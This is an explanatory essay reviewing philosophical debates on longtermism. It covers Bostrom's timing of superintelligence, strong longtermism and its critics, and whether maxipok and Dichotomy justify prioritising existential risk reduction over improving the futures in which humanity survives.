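Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* criticizes recent papers by Bostrom and by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, which he finds very uncharacteristic of someone whose earlier papers helped to found longtermism. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. In his view, nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom does not discuss consent.

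Bostrom does consider how much people care about their relatives. Grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but grandchildren might want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, so he thinks the two effects may roughly cancel out. But this does not answer Häggström's point about future generations. Many people want humanity to continue after they die, which gives them a further reason for caution that nothing in the model offsets.

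The 97% limit also depends on simply adding up years of life. By the same calculation, a policy certain to kill 97% of people would be slightly better than doing nothing if it gave each survivor 1,400 years. Very few people would accept that. Bostrom tries making each additional year of life count for less, which makes the model more cautious, but usually not by much. In one case with a 20% risk, the best delay rises from zero to about a year.

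In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told a critical reader that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated correct view, and is therefore worth studying separately. He had also planned to analyse which timing would be best for humanity's long-term survival, but he postponed this and warned that he might never do it.

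The 2026 paper develops Section IV of *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and does not retract that paper's main argument. In a footnote, Bostrom still cites *Astronomical Waste* as showing that very long delays can be best from an impersonal point of view if they reduce existential risk.

### How the value premise sets the price of delay

An earlier model, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), comes closer to the analysis that Bostrom left out. It weighs the danger of launching superintelligence too early against the danger that some other catastrophe happens while we wait. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few per cent, and adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher one.

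We can compare the two approaches by using the same AI risk in each. Suppose it is 20% now and falls by 10% a year. The best time to launch then depends on what we lose by waiting:

| What we lose by waiting | Loss per year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people die, at Bostrom's assumed rate | 2.5% | 8 months | 19% |
| Existing people die, at today's rate | 0.8% | 11 years | 6% |
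| Another catastrophe may destroy the future first | 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% |
| Cosmic resources go to waste | One billionth | 160 years | 1 in 100 million |

A total utilitarian counts only the last two losses as significant, so they see little harm in delay. Someone who cares only about existing people sees much more harm in it. The 160-year figure is unrealistic, because safety research would probably slow down long before then, and there would be little point in waiting once it had.

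The level of other risks matters too. If other dangers had a 1% chance of destroying humanity each year, a total utilitarian should wait only about eight years and accept an AI risk of 9%.

These calculations also assume that a delay ends when we want it to. Bostrom warns that a pause might drive development towards less careful groups, lead to a totalitarian system of enforcement or turn into a permanent ban. For a total utilitarian, a permanent ban could be an existential catastrophe, so even a 1% chance of a permanent ban would matter far more than a delay of a few decades.

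## What does the thesis ask of us, and of how much of our resources?

Bostrom addressed his 2003 advice to utilitarians, and his later rule, maxipok, applies only when people act out of impersonal concern for humankind. Many people also believe that they should keep promises and put their families first, and that some acts are wrong however much good they do. They could agree that the far future matters most to the value of our options and still deny that they have a duty to act accordingly. Greaves and MacAskill argue that most of them do have this duty.

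### From value to duty

Deontic strong longtermism (DSL) is the claim that, in the most important decisions people face today, we ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. Like its axiological counterpart, ASL, it is an *ex ante* thesis, so someone who funds a sensible project that unluckily fails has done nothing wrong.

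Greaves and MacAskill's "stakes-sensitivity argument" for DSL has two premises and a conclusion:

1. We ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious moral constraint stands in the way, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet all three conditions.
3. So in those decisions, we ought to choose a near-best option.

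If ASL is true, the near-best options are the ones that DSL describes, so DSL follows.

Greaves and MacAskill support the first premise with familiar cases. Kant held that you must not lie even to save a friend's life, and a common objection is that he ignored how much was at stake. We are allowed to buy luxuries, live with our families and avoid serious danger in peacetime, but perhaps not in wartime. The premise still leaves room for the view that torture is always wrong, or that you may always save your own child. In a footnote, they deny that good long-term results would have justified the guillotine, partly because France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

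The second premise is most plausible for someone who is choosing a career or deciding where to send money they already plan to give. Switching to a different charity violates nobody's rights and requires little sacrifice from the donor. The premise is less clearly true when someone is deciding how much to give in the first place. Greaves and MacAskill claim that the stakes are very high "at least" on their main and low estimates of the future population. On the restricted estimate of 10^14 lives, pandemic spending does about as much good as malaria nets, so the choice between them matters little. The stakes remain high at that population only on the estimate for AI safety spending.

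### Duties to people who might never exist

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen grants ASL but doubts that DSL follows. The 2019 paper he is responding to focused on making future people's lives better on average, but anything that does this on a large scale also changes who those people are.

His main example is Hiroko, who wants a child but has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who will be able to see. Mogensen assumes that blindness makes a life worse, though still well worth living, and he agrees that it would be better to wait. To test whether Hiroko has a duty to wait, he changes her options:

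- If she can have only a blind child or no child, she may have the blind child.
- If she can have only a sighted child or no child, she may have no child.

It would then be surprising if she were not allowed to have the blind child instead of the sighted one. Permissions do not always combine in this way, so this is not a proof. You may miss lunch with a friend to attempt a dangerous rescue, and you may play video games instead of attempting the rescue, but you may not miss the lunch to play video games. The danger of the rescue explains why the permissions do not combine there. Mogensen finds no similar explanation in Hiroko's case, even if she would be equally happy with or without a child.

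He then imagines that Hiroko faces the same choice repeatedly. If she may conceive without waiting in one case, she may presumably do so in every case, even though the total loss of value grows without limit. So high stakes alone do not seem to create a duty. But a defender of the first premise can object that duties can appear as the total at stake grows, so planning to choose the worse outcome a million times is relevantly different from choosing it once.

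To explain how so much value could fail to create a duty, Mogensen borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert. Some reasons are strong enough to justify an action but not to require it. You would be justified in missing lunch to save a life at great personal risk, but you don't have to take the risk. Perhaps the value of a new happy life works the same way. A society could then justifiably make sacrifices for a flourishing future without having a duty to. Mogensen also considers adding that we must avoid creating miserable lives, in which case preventing a terrible future could still be a duty.

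Greaves and MacAskill reply that governments clearly ought to fight climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If we had no duties in such cases, governments would have hardly any duty to protect future people from climate change.

This reply works against the view that we owe nothing to people whose identities depend on our choices, but it does not establish a duty as strong as DSL. Climate change also threatens people alive today, and a child born in 2026 could easily live to 2100. Climate change might make some future lives not worth living, which would matter even on Mogensen's view. These are reasons to cut emissions, but they do not imply that we must do whatever is near-best for the far future.

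Another possible difference is that emissions harm future people, while a donor who declines to fund an asteroid survey only fails to protect them. The philosopher Charlotte Unruh, who gave a talk in April 2026 called *Against a Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, has pointed out that causing harm is intuitively worse than failing to provide a benefit. So we might have a duty not to wreck the climate but no duty to make the future as good as possible.

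Someone who takes this position must still explain how emissions harm people who would not otherwise have existed. One answer is that we harm people by causing them to exist with pain or disease, even if their lives are worth living. Mogensen rejects this as a solution to Hiroko's case. A duty not to harm could also support part of the longtermist programme. People who build a technology that might kill everyone are creating a danger, so the duty would apply to them more directly than to a donor who could pay for protection.

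### Many small claims against a few large ones

Another objection is to adding up benefits to different people. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. To free him, we would have to interrupt a World Cup match for everyone watching. Many philosophers think we should free him however many viewers there are.

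Value and duty would not conflict if freeing Jones were also the better outcome. But Mogensen concludes that with enough viewers, it would be better to leave Jones where he is, though we still ought to free him. A slightly milder pain for many more people seems worse than Jones's pain, and a still milder pain for many more again seems worse than that. Continuing this way, we reach an enormous number of people who are merely annoyed at missing the match, and whose annoyance together seems worse than Jones's pain. To protect their first premise, Greaves and MacAskill could count Jones's claim to be rescued as a serious moral constraint, but then a dying patient's claim might count as one too.

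Mogensen does not think this case settles the matter for longtermism, since future people could gain or lose a great deal. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, thinks the problem is more serious. Cases such as lying to save ten lives make the first premise look plausible, but each person saved has more at stake than the person deceived, so these cases do not show that many small claims can outweigh a large one. Heikkinen imagines that Lisa has $1 million for medical treatment. She can save one life now or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments for a million people over several centuries. Strong longtermism seems to favour the foundation, while anti-aggregative views, which restrict the adding up of small claims, favour saving the life.

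Most work on existential risk aims to prevent deaths rather than minor ailments, but it gives each person only a tiny chance of being saved. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives the example of Arthur, a philanthropist who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would reduce the probability of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country from one in a million to one in two million. That saves 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment.

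There are two ways to compare the claims. The first, *ex ante*, is to compare each person's prospects. Each patient can avoid almost certain death, while each of the 100 million people gains a one-in-two-million chance of survival. To decide whether the small claims count against the large ones, Curran asks whether you could refuse to bear the smaller burden yourself if bearing it would spare someone else the larger one. If a child were choking across the road, you would have to help, even at a tiny risk of being hit by a car. On this test, a claim to avoid a tiny risk of death is too weak to compete with a claim to avoid near-certain death.

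Under the *ex post* method, Arthur considers the people who would actually die. If each of the 100 million faced a separate risk, he could expect the research to save about 50 of them. But a catastrophe kills everyone or no one, so the research will almost certainly save nobody. Arthur cannot tell the patients that he let them die because 50 other people would otherwise have died.

Curran concludes that both methods require Arthur to treat the patients, so the longtermist choice would be wrong, not merely optional. The argument assumes that future people have claims on us just as present people do, so it does not rely on the non-identity problem. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran also argues that longtermism is largely incompatible with contractualism, which asks whether we can justify our actions to each person they affect.

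### Does voting answer the objection?

Greaves and MacAskill reply that duties often rest on tiny benefits to each person. They mention voting, joining an important protest, reducing one's carbon footprint and fighting for Britain in the Second World War. In each case, one person's action hardly changes anyone else's prospects, but at least some are duties.

Heikkinen answers that small claims can matter, but not when they compete with much larger ones. You may have a duty to vote, but not if you would have to leave someone to die on the way to the polling station. Greaves and MacAskill concede something similar in a footnote, noting that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people.

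This exception covers Arthur's ten patients but not malaria nets, because nobody knows in advance which children the nets will save. If a net costs $5 and saving a life costs $4,000, each net has a 1 in 800 chance of saving someone. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of AI safety work improves everyone's chance of avoiding catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. That benefit to each person is 125 times smaller than the benefit of a net, a much narrower gap than the one between Arthur's patients and the 100 million.

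The gap is far wider for a single donor. A $10,000 gift to AI safety improves each person's chances by only 1 in 10 billion, while each net it could have bought still has a 1 in 800 chance of saving a life. This fits Schmidt and Barrett's (2023) suggestion in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. But if we compare likely outcomes rather than each person's chances, nets have a large advantage even for a government, because they would almost certainly save many lives, while the AI work would probably make no difference.

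Anti-aggregative views also need limits. A view that always put identified people first would save one patient instead of vaccinating a population and saving millions. To avoid this, Heikkinen assumes that the long-term option does more good than helping people now, but not overwhelmingly more. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, AI safety work saves 4,000 times as many lives as bed nets, and on their main estimate it saves 40 trillion times as many. If either figure is right, a moderate anti-aggregative view might favour the far future. Heikkinen still thinks longtermists should argue against anti-aggregative views instead of accommodating them, since nearly all longtermist projects offer either small benefits or tiny chances of large ones.

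### How many decisions does the thesis cover?

Bostrom told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", which seems to leave little room for anything else. Greaves and Tarsney think the standard argument supports a more limited conclusion, which they call minimal longtermism. They contrast it with a more ambitious view, expansive longtermism:

| | Minimal | Expansive |
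|---|---|---|
| What greatly improves the far future | Perhaps only work on a few risks from technology | A very wide variety of projects |
| Which decisions it covers | Some giving, career and policy decisions | Nearly all decisions by nearly everyone |
| How much spending it supports | Perhaps less than 2% of world output | Remains true even if more than 50% of world output goes to the far future |

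The standard argument compares ways to spend money that could go to any cause, but most decisions offer a narrower set of options. A transport minister cannot spend the bus budget on AI safety, and someone deciding what to have for breakfast is choosing only among foods.

The far future could still matter indirectly. Someone who gives part of her savings to pandemic prevention has a little more to give if she buys cheaper cereal. A good breakfast might also make her more productive, and her work might slightly affect economic growth, which could affect the far future. Greaves and Tarsney call this the "many levers" argument and find it suggestive but inconclusive.

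Its force depends on how much is at stake. Suppose a cheaper breakfast saves $1, and one ten-thousandth of that eventually reaches work on existential risk. The saving is worth a one-cent donation to nets if money spent on that work does 100 times as much good as money spent on nets, and a million-dollar donation if it does ten billion times as much.

Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, gives three reasons to doubt that far-future effects usually outweigh near-future ones:

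- **Large effects rarely last.** Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.
- **Possible good and bad effects often cancel out.** Even now, it is hard to say whether Rome's sacking of Carthage made the world better or worse.
- **We don't know about some of our best options.** Perhaps treating 17 particular children for blindness on particular days would transform history, but no donor could identify them.

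He allows that the asteroid survey may be an exception, since extinction lasts and astronomers can predict impacts well. But his figure of $7 per life for the survey appears to omit the chance of an impact. He gives a 1 in 6,000 chance of an impact this century, a one-in-a-million chance that an impact would cause extinction, and at least 10^13 future lives. Multiplying these gives about 1,700 expected lives, or $42,000 per life for a $70 million survey. On his lowest population estimate, the survey therefore costs about ten times as much per life as nets, even if detection always prevents extinction. It would cost less per life than nets if the future population were large enough.

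Thorstad's argument mainly challenges the broader thesis of 2019, and the narrower one of 2021 could survive even if he is right about everyday choices. But he also doubts some of the projects the later thesis depends on. We know less about engineered pandemics and dangerous AI than about asteroids, and attempts to help can backfire. Effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hoping to make the industry safer, but the money may have helped build dangerous systems. He adds that the argument for a duty to pursue far-future benefits is weaker if they do not greatly exceed near-future ones.

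### How much money should go to the far future?

The best opportunities may run out as spending grows. Greaves and Tarsney illustrate this by assuming that each doubling of spending brings the same additional benefit, so the value of an extra dollar halves each time spending doubles. They apply this assumption both to reducing existential risk and to ordinary consumption.

They suppose that the world spends 0.001% of its output, or about $1 billion a year, on reducing existential risk. Let R be the number of times more good an extra dollar does there than when given to someone living on $500 a year. If everyone lived on $500, consumption would take up 4% of world output. The best ratio of spending on existential risk to spending on consumption is then

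R × 0.001% ÷ 4% = R ÷ 4,000.

| R | Best share of world output for reducing existential risk |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 71% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.6% |

Greaves and Tarsney give the figures for 10 and 10,000, and the others follow from the same formula. They have the impression that some longtermists think R is 10 or less, while others think it is at least 10,000. People who agree that an extra dollar should go to reducing existential risk can therefore disagree about whether the world should spend less than 1% of its output on it or more than two-thirds.

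The rule also helps assess Greaves and MacAskill's doubt about whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. Under the rule, raising that share from 0.001% to 10% would make an extra dollar 10,000 times less valuable. To still do ten times as much good as a dollar spent on nets, an extra dollar would therefore have to do 100,000 times as much good as nets now. The restricted estimate for AI safety is only 4,000 times as much. On the main estimate, an extra dollar would still do billions of times as much good as nets after the increase, so their doubt makes sense only if returns fall much faster than the rule implies or the main estimate is far too high. Greaves and Tarsney consider the evidence for the rule far from conclusive.

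If the best share were 71%, each person would have about $3,570 a year left to live on. Greaves and Tarsney describe an even bleaker world in which most people work on asteroid defence, AI safety or counterterrorism, with little healthcare and no arts or entertainment. They doubt that such a society could last, because people would burn out or rebel. They find it somewhat more plausible that the most useful specialised work would soon be finished. After that, the best ways to reduce risk might be education, good government and prosperity, which also help people alive today.

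Even if the best outcome required great sacrifices, we might not have a duty to make them all. But Greaves and Tarsney think we should probably still move some way towards that outcome, just as someone who refuses to give 99% of their income to the poor can still have a duty to give something. Greaves and MacAskill add that even if there is a limit to the sacrifices morality can demand, rich societies are nowhere near it.

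Such a limit protects donors, but not the people who would otherwise have received their money. Mogensen (2021) points out that philosophers usually assume utilitarianism would have us give to people in extreme poverty, when it seems to put the far future ahead of them. A donor who moves a fixed budget from malaria nets to AI safety may give up nothing, but fewer families will have nets.

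## Is reducing existential risk still the best way to improve the far future?

A society that has decided to spend money on the far future still has to choose how to spend it. Maxipok favours preventing existential catastrophe, but strong longtermism, as Greaves and MacAskill define it, is equally compatible with improving the futures in which humanity survives.

### The exchange of 2013

In a 2013 online post, Beckstead argued that Bostrom's premises do not single out existential risk. If the future is vast, any lasting improvement to it is worth a great deal, and preventing a catastrophe is only one example. Bostrom had given reasons to put existential risk ahead of faster progress, but he had not compared it with, say, a permanent improvement in social norms. Extinction is obviously a bigger problem than slightly worse norms, but which problem is best to work on also depends on how much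 effort already goes into each and how much difference more effort would make.

Beckstead's case depends on path dependence, where an early choice becomes hard to reverse. We still use the QWERTY keyboard largely because it suited early typewriters and many people learned it. One reader objected that our descendants will know far more than we do and can correct anything except extinction. Beckstead conceded that they would probably repair most flaws if they had the right values, but suggested that some might remain. If people divide the resources of space according to wealth, those who would use them best may get too little. An unfair constitution may never be amended because amending it requires too large a majority.

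Bostrom replied that weakening a principle can always make it more plausible, until it says only that we should do what is best. He also pointed out that many trajectory changes, such as getting permanently stuck in a very poor state, already count as existential catastrophes. He thought the concept of existential risk was most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. If futures instead vary by degrees, the calculation is more complicated, and he accepted that global values and coordination might affect the long-term outcome by degrees.

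### Splitting an action's value in two

*Beyond Existential Risk* carries out that more complicated calculation. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. A catastrophe is worth roughly 0. If an action changes P from P₀ to P₁ and K from K₀ to K₁, its overall impact is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The part before the plus sign is the action's "existential impact", and the part after it is its "trajectory impact".

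MacAskill and Assadi apply the split to an imaginary case. Terrorists can make bioweapons that would kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance that this will happen during the century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make the future 5% worse at every later time. If a surviving future is otherwise worth 100 units, then

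- existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1
- trajectory impact = 1 × (95 − 100) = −5.

The world government lowers the value of the future by about 4%, yet maxipok recommends it.

Which choice is better depends on how long the risk would last. The example includes the risk for only one century but the loss of quality for all time. If the 1% risk would otherwise return every century, the chance of extinction would pass 5% in the sixth century, and a government that permanently removed the risk would be the better choice. But maxipok would recommend the government even if the total risk were only 0.01%, which is hard to defend.

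### From Dichotomy to maxipok

To test maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi restate it as the claim that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action with a near-best overall impact also has a close-to-near-best existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. This has the same form as the first clause of axiological strong longtermism, with existential impact in place of far-future benefits.

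Maxipok would follow from Dichotomy and two further assumptions. Dichotomy says that the difference our civilisation makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be close to either zero or some high value, and that nothing we do can produce a future outside these two clusters. The further assumptions are that we can meaningfully change the probability of catastrophe, and that moving a future within its cluster matters very little compared with moving it from one cluster to the other.

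These additional assumptions are strong when we can reduce risk only slightly, though MacAskill and Assadi call them fairly innocuous. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of AI safety work lowers existential risk by 1 in 100,000. Making every future in which we survive about 0.001% better would do as much good. So even if all good futures were within 1% of each other in value, a project that improved them slightly could do as much good as one that made them slightly more likely.

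Dichotomy also looks doubtful at first sight. If someone became the permanent dictator of the world, the future could presumably be anything from terrible to wonderful, depending on what the dictator wanted. Defenders of Dichotomy therefore need a reason to think that outcomes in the middle of that range are very unlikely.

### Would good societies become excellent ones?

One possible reason, suggested by Bostrom, is that good civilisations tend to keep improving. Perhaps any society that can achieve 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve 90%, much as a planet's gravity pulls in objects that come close enough.

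The dictator is a problem for this view too. A dictator might discover what is morally best and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

A better argument for convergence is that if our descendants are immensely rich, even a weak concern for morality could determine how they use nearly all their resources. Suppose each extra dollar people spend on themselves matters less to them than the last, while each dollar they give to good causes matters the same small amount. Someone who keeps the first $1 million and gives away the rest will give away half of a $2 million fortune, but 99.9999% of a trillion dollars.

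MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires also have no natural limit, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. Rivalry can also remove the limit from a desire that one person could satisfy, as when many people all want to be the richest in the world and so never stop wanting more. And people who spend their fortunes on moral aims may have the wrong aims, such as filling the universe with temples to their god.

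The online symposium that Tremlett hosted in March 2025 produced a similar range of opinion. One participant expected some convergence because cultures are becoming more alike and many moral disagreements come from ignorance. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, expected people to agree on preventing needless suffering when doing so requires little sacrifice, but not on whether it is good to create happy people. Tremlett wondered whether intolerant and expansionist creeds are the most likely to win, in which case agreement might be bad.

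Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that a narrow target is not necessarily hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because people set out to build them. The future could likewise be excellent if enough people aim for that. But this is a reason to increase the number of people who do, which is a trajectory change.

### Is there a limit to how good things can get?

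Dichotomy might also be true if value has a ceiling that most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free, peaceful and wonderfully happy. Few of us would trade it for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill was reluctant to trade it even for a 10% chance of a utopia twenty times the size, though a total utilitarian would accept that trade.

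The ceiling has to be at the right height, however. Suppose again that n good lives are worth n ÷ (n + c), but let c vary instead of fixing it at 10^12. The larger c is, the more lives it takes to get near the ceiling of 1. About 10^11 people have lived so far, and if we treat all their lives as good, the formula gives:

| c | Share of the maximum reached already | Share after 10^14 more lives |
|---|---|---|
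| 10^9 | 99% | Over 99.99% |
| 10^12 | 9% | 99% |
| 10^20 | One billionth | One millionth |

Only the middle row supports Dichotomy. If c is 10^9, almost nothing is left to gain, so the case for strong longtermism fails. If c is 10^20, a long and happy future on Earth achieves almost none of the possible value, so survival alone is far from enough to achieve most of it.

It is also hard to believe that badness has a similar limit. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which the whole Solar System supports beings in agony. We can accept it, or use a technology that has a probability p of bringing a painless end and otherwise creates ten times as many sufferers. If ten times the suffering is ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if p is above 0.9. (They give the condition as p below 0.1, apparently because they have swapped the two probabilities.)

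Suppose that the value of the future has a low upper limit but no lower limit. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, so the worst possible future could be 10^22 times as bad as a utopia in one system is good. Even a tiny chance of that outcome would make survival bad in expectation, and the theory would recommend extinction instead of maxipok. One reader on the EA Forum replied that future beings will probably be able to end lives they find unbearable. That makes vast suffering less likely, but the argument for maxipok would hold only if vast suffering were almost impossible.

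### When only the best will do

The remaining defence of Dichotomy, which does not need a ceiling, is that the best way of using matter and energy may produce vastly more value than any other. MacAskill and Assadi call the product of this hypothetical best use "valorium". For someone who values only pleasure, it might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that made valorium everywhere would have an enormously good future, and every other future would be almost worthless in comparison.

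They make this precise by asking whether the best uses of resources are over a thousand times as good as the average of the other likely beneficial uses. The restriction to likely uses matters because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but a rare arrangement can still be likely if people try to make it, as General Motors does with cars.

The evidence on how intense pleasure can be is thin and conflicting. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But our senses respond less and less to each increase in light, sound or weight, and pleasure may work similarly.

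We can also consult our own preferences. Would you give up ten years as good as the best moments of your life for three days of the best experience possible, followed by years that feel like nothing? If not, you probably don't think the best possible experience is more than about 1,200 times as good as your own best moments. But evolution may have limited our imagination. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a minute but can hardly gain as much in that time, which may be why we feel intense pain more easily than intense joy. Other kinds of mind might be capable of much better experiences, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

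Even if this defence is right, it gives little support to the usual work on existential risk. Tyler John, an AI researcher who took part in Tremlett's symposium, guessed that a civilisation that settles space will by default achieve about 0.0001% of the possible value. Preventing extinction is then worth a millionth of the maximum. Raising the chance that we use 1% of the universe in the best way by one percentage point would be worth 0.01 × 0.01, or a ten-thousandth, which is a hundred times as much. On this view, most happy futures belong in the near-worthless cluster, so preventing an asteroid impact mainly moves us from one near-worthless future to another.

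### Divided resources and uncertain theories

MacAskill and Assadi have two more general objections to Dichotomy. One is that different groups may control different parts of space. Suppose valorium is worth 1,000 units per star and everything else is worth 1. If groups that make valorium control 30% of the stars, the average is about 301 units per star, which is in neither cluster. Increasing their share to 31% would make the future about 3.3% better. If we have an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the increase is worth as much as reducing existential risk by about 2.7 percentage points.

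A reader on the EA Forum thought this argument could support Dichotomy if the number of groups is very large. With 10,000 independent groups, each with a 30% chance of choosing valorium, the share choosing it will almost certainly be between 28% and 32%. Surviving futures would then be very similar, so surviving until the groups separate would matter most. But this assumes we cannot change the 30%. If better education or institutions beforehand raised each group's chance to 31%, the share would be about 31% in nearly all surviving futures.

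The other objection is that we are uncertain whether Dichotomy is true. Someone who gives 50% probability to Dichotomy and 50% to a view on which futures vary smoothly should expect many futures to fall in the middle. Dichotomy might still dominate the calculation if the best futures would be far better on the theories that support it. But this reasoning leads to fanaticism again, this time about moral theories instead of lotteries. Suppose we give a 10% probability to valorium being 1,000 times as good as ordinary uses, 1% to its being 100,000 times as good, and 0.1% to its being ten billion times as good. These contribute 100, 1,000 and ten million to the expected ratio, so the most extreme theory we have thought of always dominates.

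### Do only extinctions last?

Someone could reject Dichotomy and still prefer to reduce risk because they think the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade. Dictatorships fall and values change, but extinction is permanent. MacAskill and Assadi call this view "persistence scepticism".

They point out that persistence scepticism supports a different rule from maxipok, which is to maximise the probability that civilisation originating with humans survives. A permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe, but the persistence sceptic thinks there are no permanent tyrannies, so we need not make a special effort to prevent them. The survival rule would also give little weight to preventing an AI takeover, even one that killed everybody, if the machines carried on a civilisation of their own. Anyone who accepts persistence scepticism must therefore give up much of what maxipok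 was supposed to recommend.

MacAskill and Assadi reject persistence scepticism because they think lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. It could happen if AI enforces institutions, or if the first settlers of star systems can defend them. Events before lock-in could also matter, since a dictator who holds power for ten years might use the time to secure another twenty, and by then have the technology to keep power permanently.

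Mogensen disagreed in Tremlett's symposium. He guessed that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in and thought improvements to values and institutions are much more likely to fade unless some lock-in preserves them. But he added that the case for preventing extinction also depends on a lasting effect, because survival becomes stable only if humanity gets through a time of perils.

Following the survival rule also achieves less if total extinction is unlikely. Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth, including AI systems, dies out this century at well below 1%. MacAskill tentatively estimated a 1–5% chance of passing a point after which intelligent life would never return. Eliminating a 1% risk would make the future only about 1% better in expectation. By contrast, Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development,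 estimated a chance of about 90% that, without a global ban, a misaligned superintelligence destroys all life on Earth this century.

### How much of the dispute is about words?

Some readers on the EA Forum thought that *Beyond Existential Risk* had chosen an easy target. One argued that maxipok, which Bostrom called a rule of thumb, cannot be true or false and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other simple rules. This reader doubted that Bostrom would have accepted the precise version, and proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most lock-ins that predictably take us away from the best futures leave us with less than 10% of the value we would otherwise have had. On this view, lock-ins that bad are already existential catastrophes, so someone who follows maxipok will try to prevent them.

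Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how the term is defined. Greaves (2023) compares several definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Defining the term as premature extinction leaves out permanent tyranny. If it is defined by the value actually lost, we may not know for centuries whether a catastrophe has occurred. Bostrom and Ord instead refer to lost "potential". Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling. If potential means the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship has not reduced it, although almost everyone would call the takeover a catastrophe. She concludes that potential is best understood as expected value. An existential catastrophe is then an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future.

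How large is a "large fraction"? Greaves suggests 90% but says that 50% would also be reasonable. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) is much stricter, and counts a future as near-worthless only if its value is within 0.1% of zero on a scale where an exceptionally good but feasible future is worth 100%. Suppose that such a future is worth 100 units and that we currently expect 10. The same event can then be a catastrophe on one definition and not on another:

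| Expected value after the event | Loss of over 50% | Loss of over 90% | Within 0.1 units of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 units | No | No | No |
| 3 units | Yes | No | No |
| 0.5 units | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.05 units | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A campaign against a regime that would leave us with 3 units reduces existential risk if an existential catastrophe means losing at least 50% of our potential. If the threshold is 90%, the campaign has only a trajectory impact, but it is just as valuable.

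The distinction can disappear when the future could easily go either way. Greaves discusses the "existential eucatastrophe", an event that is as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. Suppose the world is equally likely to adopt an excellent constitution worth 100 units or a poor one worth 10. The expected value is 55, so adopting the poor one loses 45 units, or 82% of the expected value, and adopting the excellent one gains the same amount. If the threshold for an existential catastrophe is a loss of 50% of expected value, someone who campaigns for the excellent constitution is both preventing a catastrophe and promoting a eucatastrophe.

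Much of the disagreement is therefore about definitions, but not all of it, because the world government that makes the future 5% worse does not cause an existential catastrophe under any of these definitions. Bostrom's defenders can say that such cases are rare, or that we can seldom recognise them in advance. The reader who proposed the weaker Dichotomy also complained that MacAskill and Assadi show that better actions may exist without showing how to find them. MacAskill and Assadi do suggest looking for "grand challenges", where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their examples include the legal rights of digital minds and the rules for claiming resources in space. They also suggest delaying some irreversible decisions or requiring major treaties to be renewed, but they do not estimate how much good any of this work would do.

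Maxipok may also be easier for rivals to agree on. Another reader observed that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

### Surviving and flourishing

Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays, argues for improving the futures in which we survive. It treats the value of the future as the product of two numbers. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. "Flourishing" is how good we expect the future to be if we survive, as a percentage of the best feasible future.

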